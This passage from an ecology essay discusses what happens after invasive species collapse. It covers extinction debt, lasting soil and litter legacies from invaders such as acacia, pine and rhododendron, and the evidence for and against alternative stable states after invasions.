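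Kuussaari and colleagues (2009), in *Extinction debt*, define the debt in a way that is easier to apply to real communities, as the number or proportion of a habitat's specialist species that will eventually die out as the community reaches a new equilibrium after a disturbance. Their examples of disturbances include invasions by introduced species and habitat destruction.

A common way to estimate the size of the debt is the species–area relationship, the observation that larger areas hold more species:

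S = cA^z

S is the number of species, A is the area of usable habitat, c is a constant for the region, and z describes how steeply the number of species rises with area. Suppose that z is 0.25, that a forest has 100 native species, and that an invasive plant makes half of it unusable for them. The number the forest can support in the long run is

100 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 84

About 16 species are therefore committed to extinction. If those that remain die out at a rate of 1% a year, the number extinct after t years is 16 × (1 − e^(−0.01t)). After 50 years, about 6 species are extinct and another 10 are still committed to extinction. A survey in that year would find about 94 of the original 100 species, and someone unaware of the extinctions to come might think the invasion fairly harmless.

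### What an early bust can save

Now suppose that the invader collapses and the whole forest quickly becomes usable again. It can support 100 species once more, so the species that were still declining can recover. This cancels the debt, but the species that have already died out stay extinct. The outcome depends on when the bust comes:

| Years from habitat loss to bust | Species already extinct | Species saved |
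|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 6 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 200 | 14 | 2 |

Even partial recovery of the habitat can save most of them. If half of the lost habitat returned after 50 years, the forest would still have about 94 species and could support about 93 in the long run, so perhaps one more would die out.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. It assumes that a declining species recovers as soon as its habitat does, but a very small population can still die out through inbreeding or a run of bad years. It also assumes that the habitat returns as soon as the invader collapses. If the invasive plant has altered the soil, or the native plants' seed banks are empty, the forest may stay unusable long after the invader has gone, and species that depend on it may continue to die out.

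The rate of loss matters as much as the timing of the bust. In the Society Islands, *Euglandina* eliminated almost all *Partula* populations within two years of reaching them, so few were left to save by the time the predator declined. Guam's trees are probably at the other extreme. Adult trees can outlive several generations of birds, which leaves much more time to restore seed dispersal.

### Do species–area estimates overstate the losses?

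He and Hubbell (2011), in *Species–area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss*, argue that ecologists are wrong to estimate extinctions by running the species–area curve backwards. Ecologists build the curve by counting species in larger and larger areas, and they count a species as soon as they find one individual. But habitat loss makes a species extinct only when it removes the habitat of every individual, which almost always takes a larger area than finding the first one.

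In the forest example, perhaps only 3 of the 100 species live entirely in the invaded half. Those 3 disappear at once, leaving 97, but the formula gives 84. He and Hubbell think ecologists have too readily attributed such gaps to extinction debt, when the method itself produces them.

Defenders of the method can reply that this objection concerns immediate losses, while the formula estimates how many species will eventually remain. The other 13 species still have some habitat, but perhaps not enough to last. The reply is sound, but it makes the estimate hard to test, because a defender can count any predicted extinction that hasn't happened as extinction debt. Better evidence would come from surveying isolated patches for decades. If the patches keep losing species faster than similar areas of continuous habitat, the debt is real.

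The result also depends on z. With z at 0.15 the forest would lose about 10 species instead of 16, and with z at 0.35 it would lose about 22. The calculation also assumes that the invader makes half the forest unusable for every native species and leaves the other half untouched, which few invaders do. The formula helps show how losses can lag behind their cause, but a forecast for a real invasion needs evidence about which species are failing to reproduce, such as the seedling estimates from Guam.

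### A butterfly that came to depend on an introduced plant

In all these cases the introduced species did the damage while it was abundant. A native species can also come to rely on an introduced species and be harmed when that species declines.

Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, followed an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly in a meadow at Carson City, Nevada. The caterpillars originally ate *Collinsia*, a small native plant that lives only briefly each year. Cattle ranching had introduced a plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*, which stays edible for much longer, and the caterpillars did well on it without special adaptation.

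Butterflies that laid their eggs on plantain therefore left more offspring. *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom* (Singer, 2011) reports that field experiments in the 1970s had already found strong natural selection for using the plant. The heritability of the females' choice of plant was about 0.9, which means that genes accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in that choice. Strong selection on such a heritable preference could change the population quickly, and by 2005 every butterfly in the meadow used plantain.

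In 1993, Singer and Parmesan warned that such insects "risk becoming dependent on continuation of the same practices", as Cosmos' *A rancher dies, and butterflies lose the farm* recounts. Ranching stopped in 2005, the plantain became effectively unavailable to the butterflies, and the population soon died out. *Collinsia* still grew there, but the butterflies no longer laid their eggs on it.

A count of butterflies in 2004 would not have revealed this, because the population was thriving on its new food. The plantain may not count as an invader under the definition used here, since it helped the butterfly while the plant lasted. The case gives managers a reason to check which native species rely on an introduced plant before removing it, and perhaps to remove it gradually.

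The extinction was only local. Butterflies of the same kind recolonised the meadow in 2013 and 2014 and fed only on *Collinsia*. Singer and Parmesan note that this returned the system to its starting point, so the cycle could begin again.

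## Altered soils and physical habitats

After an invader collapses, the ground it occupied may remain unsuitable for native species, and any extinction debt leads to further extinctions in the meantime. Invasive plants can alter the soil's chemistry, the organisms in it and the shape of the ground. How long each change lasts depends on what has to happen to undo it. Surplus nutrients have to leave the soil, dead needles have to rot, and lost fungi have to arrive from elsewhere.

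Most of the evidence comes from plants that people removed, rather than from natural collapses. Work crews often haul the dead plants away and return for years to kill seedlings. After a natural die-off, the dead plants would stay where they fell and some live ones would probably remain, but nobody would have trampled or dug up the ground. Legacies that depend on litter and roots might therefore last longer than these studies suggest, while any effects of the clearing itself would be absent.

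### Nitrogen

Acacias and many other members of the pea family have bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen gas from the air into forms plants can use. When such a plant invades poor soil, its fallen leaves add nitrogen to the ground. This can help fast-growing weeds outcompete native plants adapted to poor soil.

*Acacia saligna*, an Australian tree, has formed extensive woodlands in the fynbos, a South African shrubland that grows on acidic sand with little nitrogen. *Acacia saligna's soil legacy effects persist up to 10 years after clearing* (Nsikani, Novoa and colleagues, 2017) compared the soil under dense acacia, in cleared areas and in areas that managers had kept free of the tree. The comparison covered three sites, where clearing had begun two, six and ten years earlier.

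Nitrate, a form of nitrogen that plants take up easily, was higher in cleared areas than in invaded or uninvaded ones, even after ten years. But the invasion itself had not measurably raised nitrogen levels, so the extra nitrate can't simply be left over from the invasion. Nsikani and colleagues suggest that clearing contributed by letting the sun warm the soil, which sped up the bacteria that produce nitrate, and that debris from the felled acacias and from weeds then kept the supply going.

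A nitrogen surplus fades only if more nitrogen leaves the soil than enters it. Rain washes nitrate out of sand, some bacteria turn it back into gas, and fire drives off some of the soil's nitrogen. Native fynbos plants also help, because their litter contains little nitrogen and rots slowly. Six years after clearing, total nitrogen at the wettest of the three sites was almost 90% lower than in the invaded and uninvaded areas, but nitrate, the form that weeds use, was still high.

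Nitrogen surpluses can also shrink within a few years. Nsikani and colleagues cite a 2008 study of black locust, another nitrogen-fixing tree, in a North American pine and oak woodland. The changes lasted more than four years after clearing, but soil nitrogen approached its earlier level once people restored the site.

### Acidity

The acacias had a clearer effect on acidity, raising soil pH by between 0.6 and 1.8 units. Each unit represents a tenfold change in the concentration of hydrogen ions, which make soil acidic, so that concentration fell to between about a quarter and a sixtieth of its original level. Nsikani and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of litter the trees drop, which can release ammonia and use up hydrogen ions as it decays.

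The soil becomes acidic again only if acids build up faster than the old litter neutralises them. Rain and native shrub litter can both contribute, and raking up or burning the acacia litter should speed recovery. Soil pH was partway between the invaded and uninvaded levels at the sites cleared two and six years earlier, but at the site cleared ten years earlier it was still similar to that under living acacias.

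The site cleared first had not recovered the most, so time since clearing was not the only influence on recovery. Each site represented only one interval since clearing, and the sites also differed in rainfall, soil, fire and how often crews had returned to pull up seedlings. The study therefore shows that altered acidity can last ten years, but not how quickly it usually fades. Following the same sites for another decade would give a better estimate.

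Native plants may fail to return for reasons other than lasting changes in the soil. Nsikani and colleagues write that altered soil alone often does not harm returning native species, though they base this on unpublished data. They advise managers to focus on removing acacia seedlings and other weeds instead of trying to restore the original soil chemistry.

### Needles and leaf litter

A thick layer of dead leaves or needles can block light and keep seeds from reaching the soil. The layer disappears as fungi, bacteria and small animals break it down, or when someone burns it or rakes it away.

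Foresters planted lodgepole pine, a North American tree, in southern Chile in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to stop soil erosion, and it spread from the plantations. Fuentes-Lillo, García and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Control*, tested the effects of removing the pines. They marked out 12 pairs of plots in an open forest of monkey puzzle trees and another 12 pairs on the Patagonian steppe, which naturally has no trees. In one plot of each pair, they cut down every pine and carried the wood away, taking care not to damage the soil or the native plants.

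Two years later, some physical conditions had improved. On the steppe, for example, the soil was about as moist as in plots that had contained almost no pine. But neither the number of native plant species nor their abundance had detectably recovered at either site.

Fuentes-Lillo and colleagues think that slow-rotting pine needles are one of the reasons. This is plausible in the forest, where felling made no detectable difference to the amount of pine litter. On the steppe, their statistical comparison shows that pine litter fell to near the level in uninvaded plots, but they describe it as constant in their discussion. If the comparison is right, needles can't be the only obstacle there. Fuentes-Lillo and colleagues also suggest that a shortage of native seeds and changes in soil fungi contribute, but they measured neither.

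Two growing seasons is also a short time for slow-growing plants in a cold climate. The study treats the lack of a significant difference between felled and unfelled plots as a sign of a legacy, but with 12 pairs at each site, it could easily have missed the beginning of a recovery. Raking the needles from an additional set of felled plots would test more directly whether the litter matters.

### Rhododendron and the claim that it poisons the soil

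Some plants release chemicals that harm their neighbours, an effect called allelopathy. After the plants are gone, the harm fades only when microbes break down the toxins, water washes them away, or something in the soil binds them. *Rhododendron ponticum*, an evergreen shrub introduced to Britain in 1763, has a reputation for poisoning the soil long after its removal. It is one of the best test cases for a chemical legacy because the damage is long-lasting and researchers have tested several explanations for it.

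For *Understorey plant community composition reflects its invasion history decades after invasive Rhododendron*, Maclean, Mitchell and colleagues surveyed oak woods in western Scotland, including 37 plots that people had cleared of dense rhododendron at various times over the previous 30 years. The number of plant species returned to normal within 10 to 20 years, but only because mosses and liverworts became more diverse than in uninvaded woods. Grasses and forbs (non-woody flowering plants other than grasses) remained scarce even in the plots cleared longest ago, and total plant cover levelled off at about two-thirds of normal.

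The soil did not explain this. Acidity, nutrient levels and the carbon-to-nitrogen ratio showed no significant change as rhododendron density increased. Acidity and the carbon-to-nitrogen ratio also showed no trend with time since clearing. Those measurements don't rule out toxins, so the team also ran an experiment, described in *Seed limitation, not soil legacy effects, prevents native understory from establishing*.

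The experiment took place on the Scottish island of Arran, in a wood first cleared of rhododendron in 1988. The team divided 100 one-metre-square plots among ten combinations of treatments: sowing native seeds, removing the existing vegetation (mostly moss), adding fertiliser, and adding activated carbon, which binds the suspected toxins. After two years, the carbon and the fertiliser had made no difference. The sown species covered 17% of the ground where the moss was intact and 42% where the team had removed it.

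This is good evidence that missing seeds and a barrier of moss were preventing recovery. It is weaker evidence that rhododendron never poisons the soil, because the experiment began 25 years after the first clearing, and any toxins might have broken down by then. Repeating the experiment in the first year after clearing would show whether toxins are present at that stage. The team also fenced out deer and sowed about 46,000 seeds per square metre, so managers may get poorer results in a grazed wood sown with fewer seeds.

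Rhododendron probably exhausted the seed supply by shading out the plants that produced it. In a greenhouse, Maclean (2017) germinated seeds from the soil of 30 woodland sites and found fewer species in soil from both invaded and cleared sites than in soil from uninvaded ones. The clearest shortage was in seeds of grasses and similar plants. The seed supply does not recover with time alone, because new seeds have to come from living plants, which may be several kilometres away, and land where the moss has left open ground. A later section considers whether the moss can maintain itself indefinitely.

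### Soil fungi

Most plants trade sugars for water and nutrients with mycorrhizal fungi, which live in and around their roots. Garlic mustard, a European herb that has invaded forests across much of North America, does not need these fungi and produces chemicals that suppress them. *Negative effects of an allelopathic invader on AM fungal plant species* describes how this could give such invaders an advantage over native plants that depend on the fungi.

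For *Fungal communities do not recover after removing invasive Alliaria petiolata (garlic mustard)* (2019), Anthony, Stinson and colleagues pulled up garlic mustard every year in 24 plots across eight New England forests. They identified the soil fungi from their DNA after one year and after three, and compared these plots with invaded and uninvaded ones nearby.

After three years, some measures had recovered. The number of fungal species, which the invasion had raised, had fallen back to the level in uninvaded plots. The cleared plots shared an estimated 484 kinds of fungi with invaded plots after one year, but only 217 after three. Part of that decline may have occurred because the team analysed fewer DNA sequences per sample in the third year. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the number shared with uninvaded plots hardly changed, from 246 to 240.

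The mix of fungi and their proportions had not recovered. They still differed from those in the uninvaded plots and were statistically indistinguishable from those in the invaded ones. Most of the soil's chemistry also remained closer to that of the invaded plots. Anthony and colleagues think the altered soil, especially its higher pH, is preventing the original fungi from returning, but they acknowledge that the link is a correlation and that nobody knows what these plots were like before the invasion.

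After one year, the unweeded invaded plots had a smaller share of one major type of mycorrhizal fungi than the uninvaded plots, and larger shares of fungi that decompose dead matter or cause disease. By the third year those differences had gone. The density of adult garlic mustard in the unweeded plots had meanwhile dropped from 14 to 6 plants per square metre. This suggests that the balance between broad types of fungi can recover quickly during a natural decline, even if the original species do not.

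The original fungal community can return only if spores or threads reach the site and the soil suits them. Mycorrhizal fungi also need living roots to partner with. Some of the fungi that came with the invader have to die out too, which could be slow. *Olpidium brassicae*, a fungus that can carry plant viruses, was present in invaded and cleared plots but in none of the uninvaded ones, and its spores can lie dormant for up to 20 years. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work at one site where mycorrhizal communities had not fully recovered after six years of weeding.

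### Pines in New Zealand

Invasive pines need mycorrhizal fungi, which arrive with them. Lodgepole pine is the most problematic invasive conifer in New Zealand, according to *Soil and litter legacy effects of pine invasion on subsequent reinvasion* (2025). *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal result in multiple mechanisms* (2014) describes how the tree and its fungi can together change the soil in ways that persist after the trees are gone.

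Sapsford, in *Can ecosystems recover after tree invasions?*, describes a survey of 22 New Zealand sites where people had removed pines between 1 and 13 years earlier. Different parts of the soil were recovering at different speeds:

- Fungi that pines depend on were still present at least five years after removal.
- Phosphorus was higher where the pines had been denser, and it did not decline with time.
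- Fungal and bacterial communities as a whole, and the enzymes that recycle nutrients, were changing with time in a way that suggests gradual recovery.

The pine fungi may not be a true legacy. Sapsford notes that they could be living on scattered pine seedlings or on trees that survived the removal, in which case killing the remaining pines should eliminate them. The phosphorus is harder to get rid of. Unlike nitrogen, little of it escapes into the air, and it binds to soil particles, so it leaves mainly through erosion, slow leaching or the removal of plants that have absorbed it. Thirteen years is probably too short for it to decline much.

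Phosphorus was higher where the pines had been denser, so removing them early should leave less damage to reverse. Results from the Patagonian plots suggest the same, because the plots with the most pine had lost the most native plants before the felling began.

### Roots and trapped sediment

Plants also change the physical structure of a place. Cordgrass, a tall salt marsh grass, can turn open mudflat into dense meadow. Its stems slow the water so that sediment settles, and its roots hold the mud together.

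Reynolds, Glanz and colleagues (2017), in *Ghost of invasion past*, studied mudflats in San Francisco Bay after a campaign to eradicate an invasive hybrid cordgrass. They experimentally altered the plant's structure above and below the ground, and found that the cordgrass was still affecting small animals in the mud more than four years after eradication. The effects lasted because dead roots and buried stems broke down slowly, and because introduced animals that the cordgrass had helped to establish were still there.

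Microbes decompose dead roots slowly in waterlogged mud because it contains little oxygen. Sediment does not decompose, so waves or currents have to carry it away, and they may not be able to until the roots have rotted. If an invasion raised a mudflat by 20 centimetres, the dead roots held the mud in place for five years, and the water then removed one centimetre a year, the mudflat would take 25 years to return to its old level. Measurements during the first five years would show no recovery. In a sheltered bay with water too calm to move the mud, the surface would stay raised until someone dug it out.

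Reynolds and colleagues warn that researchers who stop monitoring too soon could mistake such a slow recovery for a permanent change.

### How large the legacies are on average

These cases may be unrepresentative, since researchers are more likely to study places that have obviously failed to recover. *Leaving a trace* (2026), a meta-analysis, combines the results of 46 studies of legacy effects, almost all of them about plants. It measures each effect with the log response ratio:

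lnRR = ln(X₁ / X₂)

X₁ is the average value where there may be a legacy, such as plant cover on cleared ground, and X₂ is the average on the comparison ground. If the two are equal, lnRR is 0. A halving gives −0.69 and a doubling gives +0.69, so increases and decreases by the same factor count equally. Raising e to the power of lnRR and subtracting 1 gives the proportional change, which can be expressed as a percentage. The average lnRR for plant cover or biomass (the total weight of plants) was −0.336, and e^(−0.336) is about 0.71, a reduction of about 29%.

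The table converts the main results in the appendix to *Leaving a trace*, with the 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Measure | All studies | Legacies under 5 years | Legacies over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant cover or biomass | −29% (−40 to −15) | −20% (−30 to −9) | −39% (−58 to −10) |
| Species richness | +1% (−6 to +9) | −1% (−11 to +10) | +4% (−7 to +15) |
| Soil nutrients | +3% (−9 to +17) | −8% (−20 to +6) | +41% (+1 to +96) |

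Species richness shows no detectable change, but cover or biomass is clearly lower. In the Scottish oak woods, for example, mosses kept the number of species up but did not replace the lost cover of grasses and forbs.

The meaning of the 29% depends on what X₂ was, which the appendix does not specify. If X₂ was uninvaded ground, cleared ground had 29% less vegetation than it should have had. If X₂ was ground still full of the invader, the figure might reflect only the expected loss of vegetation from removing a dominant plant. The studies also differ in whether they measured native or introduced plants, so the 29% is not specifically a loss of native vegetation.

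The larger reduction beyond five years does not show that the damage grows, because the short-term and long-term figures come largely from different places and their confidence intervals overlap. Researchers may also be more likely to keep returning to sites that are doing badly. The 41% rise in nutrients is even less certain. Its confidence interval runs from almost no increase to nearly a doubling, and a statistical test showed signs that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

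The results vary widely from study to study. The I² statistic estimates the share of this variation that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. It was about 89% for cover or biomass and about 99% or more for richness and nutrients. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular invasion, since some plants leave a strong legacy and others leave almost none. Several of the 46 studies concern pine plantations, whose legacies may differ from those of trees that spread unaided.

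African olive, a tree that has invaded parts of Australia, is one of the plants whose effects on the soil did not last. A study by Le Roux, Leishman and colleagues (2024), included in *Leaving a trace*, found that the tree altered the soil in ways that affected native legumes, but that these impacts did not persist as legacy effects. The living trees were presumably maintaining the altered conditions. As far as the soil is concerned, removing an invader like this may be enough, provided native seeds can still reach the site.

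### Soil effects and species losses over time

The meta-analysis *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined 775 studies from around the world, more than three-quarters of them about plants, to examine how impacts change as an invasion ages. Native plant diversity had declined more the longer an invasive plant had been present, but effects on the soil's physical and chemical properties tended to weaken with time.

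This is compatible with the nutrient result in *Leaving a trace* because the two analyses measure time from different starting points. Thakur and colleagues measured it from the invader's arrival, while *Leaving a trace* examines what remains after the invader has gone. A soil effect could weaken during a long invasion and still take decades to disappear afterwards.

In the simple model of damage and decay, the damage from a steady population rises and then levels off, so the model does not explain why the effect on the soil weakens while the invader is still present. Something else has to change. The invader might become less dense, each plant might have less effect, or soil organisms might adapt and begin to use up the surplus nutrients. Native plant species that have disappeared from a site have no comparable way to return while the invader still occupies it.

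The University of Bern's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts* (2025) says the findings can help managers decide when to act fast and when to monitor patiently. Acting quickly against plants that displace native species seems well supported. Waiting on soil changes is riskier, because the analysis averages across many different invaders, and soil invaded by acacia or pine may not follow that average. The analysis also compares invasions of different ages, and few of the studies it draws on could have followed one invasion from beginning to end. If the plants that arrived earliest were also the most aggressive competitors, older invasions would show greater losses even if the damage at each site had stopped growing long ago.

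## Degraded states that maintain themselves

Surplus nitrogen and buried roots eventually disappear. Other damage may persist because the degraded ecosystem maintains the conditions that prevent recovery. In a clear, shallow lake, underwater plants keep the water clear enough for their own growth by holding down the mud and limiting algae. If the plants die, mud and algae cloud the water, and too little light reaches the bottom for plants to return.

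Ecologists call the clear and cloudy conditions alternative stable states if either can persist in the same external environment. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) argue in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* that such states depend on positive feedback, in which a change leads to more change in the same direction. After a bust, an ecosystem with alternative stable states could stay degraded even if too few invaders remain to have caused the damage.

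### A model with two stable states

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, give a minimal model:

dx/dt = a − bx + r x^p/(x^p + h^p)

Here x is the amount of degradation, such as the cloudiness of a lake. The pressure from the invader that adds to it is a, and the rate at which it wears away is b. The last term is the extra degradation that existing degradation causes. It is close to zero while x is well below the threshold h, rises steeply around h, and levels off at r. The exponent p sets how steep the rise is.

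Suppose b, r and h are all 1, p is 8, and an invader slowly increases the pressure, a, on a healthy ecosystem. When a reaches 0.50, x is also about 0.50. Just before a reaches 0.66, x is still only about 0.77. With slightly more pressure, the feedback drives x up to about 1.64. If the invader then declines, bringing a back just below 0.66 doesn't reverse the collapse, because the feedback now supplies most of the degradation. The ecosystem recovers only when a falls below about 0.39, and the gap between these two thresholds is called hysteresis.

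The table shows where x settles. The last column repeats the calculation with a weaker feedback, in which p is 2.

| Pressure (a) | x as pressure rises, p = 8 | x as pressure falls, p = 8 | x in either direction, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 1.34 |

When p is 8, a bust that cuts the pressure from 0.70 to 0.50 reduces degradation by only about 14%, while one that cuts it to 0.30 reduces degradation by 82%.

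At a pressure of 0.50, the boundary between the two states is at x = 1. If people could push degradation from 1.45 to below 1 just once, it would keep falling to 0.50 without further work. Scheffer and colleagues report that this has worked in some cloudy lakes. Managers temporarily removed most of the fish, which stir up mud and eat the tiny animals that graze on algae, and the water stayed clear if nutrient levels were not too high.

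A stronger feedback could prevent recovery even after a complete bust. If r is 1.5 instead of 1, the recovery threshold falls below zero, and x stays at about 1.4 after all the invaders are gone.

The model has alternative stable states only if the steepest slope of its last term is greater than b. That slope is about 2.0 when p is 8 and about 0.65 when p is 2. With p at 2, there is still positive feedback but no hysteresis, so degradation depends only on the current pressure. A positive feedback in a real ecosystem is therefore not enough to show that the ecosystem has alternative stable states.

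### Crayfish and the fish that eat their young

The rusty crayfish in Wisconsin's lakes may be part of such a feedback. Bluegill and pumpkinseed, two native sunfish, eat young crayfish, while crayfish eat sunfish eggs and destroy the plants that shelter young sunfish. Where either is abundant, few of the other grow up.

Hansen, Ives and colleagues (2013), in *Are rapid transitions between invasive and native species caused by alternative stable states*, analysed 31 years of records from two lakes. In Trout Lake, crayfish spread and sunfish declined. In Sparkling Lake, researchers trapped adult crayfish for eight years, while changes to the fishing rules increased predation on young ones. Crayfish numbers fell about a hundredfold and sunfish became dominant.

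The team fitted a population model to both lakes. In the best-fitting version, whichever species was already established could keep the other out, but only in a narrow range of conditions. To find out how certain this was, they simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted model and refitted the model to each. In about 5% of these fits, one species had no effect on the other. Of the rest, 58% produced alternative stable states and 42% allowed crayfish and sunfish to coexist. The evidence therefore only slightly favours alternative stable states.

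Trapping may not be the only reason crayfish stayed scarce after the removal experiment ended in 2008. Drought lowered Sparkling Lake to its lowest recorded level in 2009, which exposed most of the stones where young crayfish hide. Hansen and colleagues add that the distinction may matter little to managers here, because the model allows only one outcome under most conditions.

### Grass fires and priority effects

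Some introduced grasses promote fires that favour them over trees. Dry grass carries fire into a woodland, the fire kills many of the trees and shrubs, and the grass grows back first and fuels the next fire. *Invasive‐dominated grasslands in Hawaiʻi are resilient to disturbance* notes that people brought many grasses to Hawaii as forage, so they chose ones that grow fast and produce a lot of seed. A dense woodland has the opposite feedback, because its shade suppresses the grass that would carry a fire.

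In Hawaii Volcanoes National Park, introduced bunchgrasses spread beneath open woodland of native ʻōhiʻa trees in the 1960s and 1970s. The grasses added fuel that led to wildfires in 1970 and 1987, according to *Evaluating nurse plants for restoring native woody species to degraded subtropical woodlands*. Molasses grass, an African species that forms dense mats, then took over the burned ground.

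D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack (2017), in *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire*, compared the burned ground with unburned woodland after about 25 years without fire. They found no sign that the original plant community was recovering, which suggests that repeated fires were not all that kept the woodland from returning. Shrubs produced 20 times as much new growth in the unburned woodland, mainly because several native species had hardly recolonised the burned ground. The few plants of those species that were there seemed to be growing well, so the main difficulty was probably in becoming established.

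This is consistent with a priority effect, an advantage a species has because it arrived first. Once molasses grass covers the ground, it suppresses woody seedlings, even if woody plants could have held that ground had they arrived earlier. But priority effects can weaken as the first arrivals die or thin out, and D'Antonio and colleagues cite an argument that ecologists should therefore usually regard the resulting states as transitional.

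The moss that replaced rhododendron in the Scottish oak woods may be transitional too, since it hindered the sown plants but did not keep them out. With a steady supply of seed, these plants might gradually replace the moss, although the two-year experiment was too short to show this.

Litter from dead plants can prolong the advantage of species that established first. *Nitrogen-induced hysteresis in grassland biodiversity* (2022) discusses two long-running grassland fertilisation experiments. Plant diversity recovered after researchers stopped adding nitrogen at Park Grass in England, but not at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. Park Grass staff mow the plots twice a year and remove the cut plants, whereas dense mats of litter built up in the invaded plots at Cedar Creek and may have helped introduced plants stay dominant. The sites also differ in climate and soil, so mowing and clearing half of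 the Cedar Creek plots would better test the effect of litter.

### When the nitrogen feedback broke down

The burned ground in Hawaii also gave ecologists a rare chance to see what happens when a feedback stops. Studies in the 1990s had found that introduced grasses made the soil release usable nitrogen two to four times as fast as before. The studies also found that a shortage of nitrogen was limiting the grasses' growth, so the grasses were in effect fertilising themselves. If this feedback kept native plants out, those plants should have benefited when it stopped.

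For *Self-reinforcing impacts of plant invasions change over time* (2013), Yelenik and D'Antonio returned to the sites about 17 years later and found that nitrogen release had dropped to its level before the invasion. Differences in the weather are unlikely to explain the drop, since UC Santa Barbara's *Plant Invasions* reports that rainfall was similar in both periods and that laboratory tests at constant moisture gave similar results.

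One possible cause is that rain washed the nitrogen away. Yelenik, D'Antonio and colleagues (2012) point out in *Long-term ecosystem impacts of invasions and implications for community dynamics* that the soil released nitrogen quickly during the wet winters, when the grass took up little of it. By the later measurements, molasses grass had become less abundant and was growing less.

The native plants still did not return. To find out why, Yelenik and D'Antonio planted seedlings of seven native and introduced woody species. They added nitrogen to imitate the early years of the invasion and reduced competition from the grass to imitate the later years. Five of the species grew and survived better with either treatment, so neither period was clearly better for them.

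The other two species were trees that can take nitrogen from the air, and both did better in the later conditions. One was koa, a native that spreads slowly and is sparse in the region. The other, an introduced tree that birds were already carrying into the sites, therefore benefited most.

This is strong evidence that an invader's feedback can fail without human help, and that the original ecosystem doesn't necessarily return when it does. The feedback may still have mattered, because native plants also needed a source of seed and had new competitors. Yelenik suggests planting natives when an invader is dying back and becoming patchy, since that may be when restoring them could cost the least.

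### The sceptical case

*Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, a study of algae in shallow lakes, found that the theory of alternative stable states did not account for the long-term records. It also cites a review of 135 reported regime shifts, or abrupt changes from one state to another, in fresh waters, very few of which met the criteria for a true regime shift. Descriptions of invasions nevertheless sometimes treat alternative stable states as established. The University of Cambridge, for example, describes shallow lakes as naturally existing in one of two such states, and reports research finding that invaders such as signal crayfish can push them past a tipping point.

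Some apparent stable states may be slow recoveries. This can happen even in the model above, if time is in years and p is 8. If a bust cuts a from 0.70 to 0.38, just below the recovery threshold, the ecosystem has only one stable state, the healthy one. But x takes about 22 years to fall from 1.68 to 0.50, compared with about 6 years if a is 0.30. For nearly ten of those 22 years, x falls only from 1.25 to 1.15. A team that surveyed the site at the beginning and end of that period could easily conclude that the ecosystem was stuck.

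A time lag can also resemble hysteresis. Hansen and colleagues simulated conditions that slowly worsened for crayfish and then slowly improved. The switch between crayfish and sunfish happened at a different point in each direction, even in a version of the model without alternative stable states, because the populations took time to respond. When conditions changed more gradually, the difference disappeared in that version but remained in the one with alternative stable states.

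Some field evidence for hysteresis is hard to interpret. Scheffer and colleagues give the example of Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which lost most of its underwater vegetation around 1970 as phosphorus increased. The vegetation returned in the 1990s, at a much lower phosphorus level than when it collapsed. Hysteresis would produce this pattern, but slow recolonisation by the plants might too.

Researchers also look for two common states under the same conditions. Garcia, Mesquita Filho and colleagues (2022) did this in *Alternative stable ecological states observed after a biological invasion*, using 26 years of weekly beetle catches from a Brazilian pasture. An African dung beetle that stores dung in tunnels had replaced nearly all the native tunnelling species. Under some climate conditions, the catches clustered around two mixtures, one mostly the invader and the other mostly beetles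 that live inside the dung.

The climate measure was temperature divided by humidity, each scaled to its observed range, so very different weather could give the same value. The invader also became less dominant over the years, so the two mixtures could be early and late stages of one slow change.

Experiments provide stronger evidence, but many are too short. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) reviewed 35 experiments in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*. They counted a state as stable only if it lasted long enough for all the original individuals to be replaced, including those of the longest-lived species. Thirteen experiments found alternative stable states, 8 did not, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they ended too soon. Most of the positive results came from laboratories, where 10 of the 12 conclusive experiments found alternative stable states, compared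 with 3 of 9 in the field.

By this standard, the Hawaiian grassland is not yet known to be stable. D'Antonio and colleagues found that ʻōhiʻa trunks thicken by about 1.5% a year, so they take about 47 years to double in diameter. A woodland could therefore be recovering well and still lack a mature canopy after 25 years. The scarcity of native shrubs is better evidence that the Hawaiian woodland is not recovering.

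The sceptical case doesn't rule out alternative stable states in general. *Positive feedbacks and alternative stable states in forest leaf types* found that environmental differences alone could not explain the pattern of evergreen and deciduous forests across the temperate Northern Hemisphere. New trees established at four to seven times the rate when surrounding trees had the same leaf type. Simulations showed that the measured feedbacks were strong enough to produce two alternative kinds of forest. The study did not test whether an invader can leave such a state behind.

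### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test is to raise and lower the pressure slowly enough for the ecosystem to adjust, and see whether it collapses and recovers at different levels of pressure. This takes so long that the only conclusive example Schröder and colleagues found used baker's yeast. Researchers can also start similar plots in different states and see whether they converge, or disturb an ecosystem briefly and see whether it returns to its earlier state.

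After a bust, ecologists could combine the last two methods. They would choose degraded plots with the same low density of surviving invaders, restore half of them once, for example by stripping out grass and planting native shrubs, and then leave all the plots alone. The likely interpretations are:

| Restored plots | Unrestored plots | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay restored | Stay degraded | Alternative stable states |
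| Stay restored | Recover | Slow recovery |
| Degrade again | Stay degraded | Present conditions support only the degraded state |

The surviving invaders could be causing the third outcome, which the researchers could check by removing them from some plots. The first outcome would be convincing only if the experiment lasted until the longest-lived plants had been replaced, which could take centuries in a forest. The plots would also need similar access to native seed, because otherwise a shortage of seed could look like a stable state.

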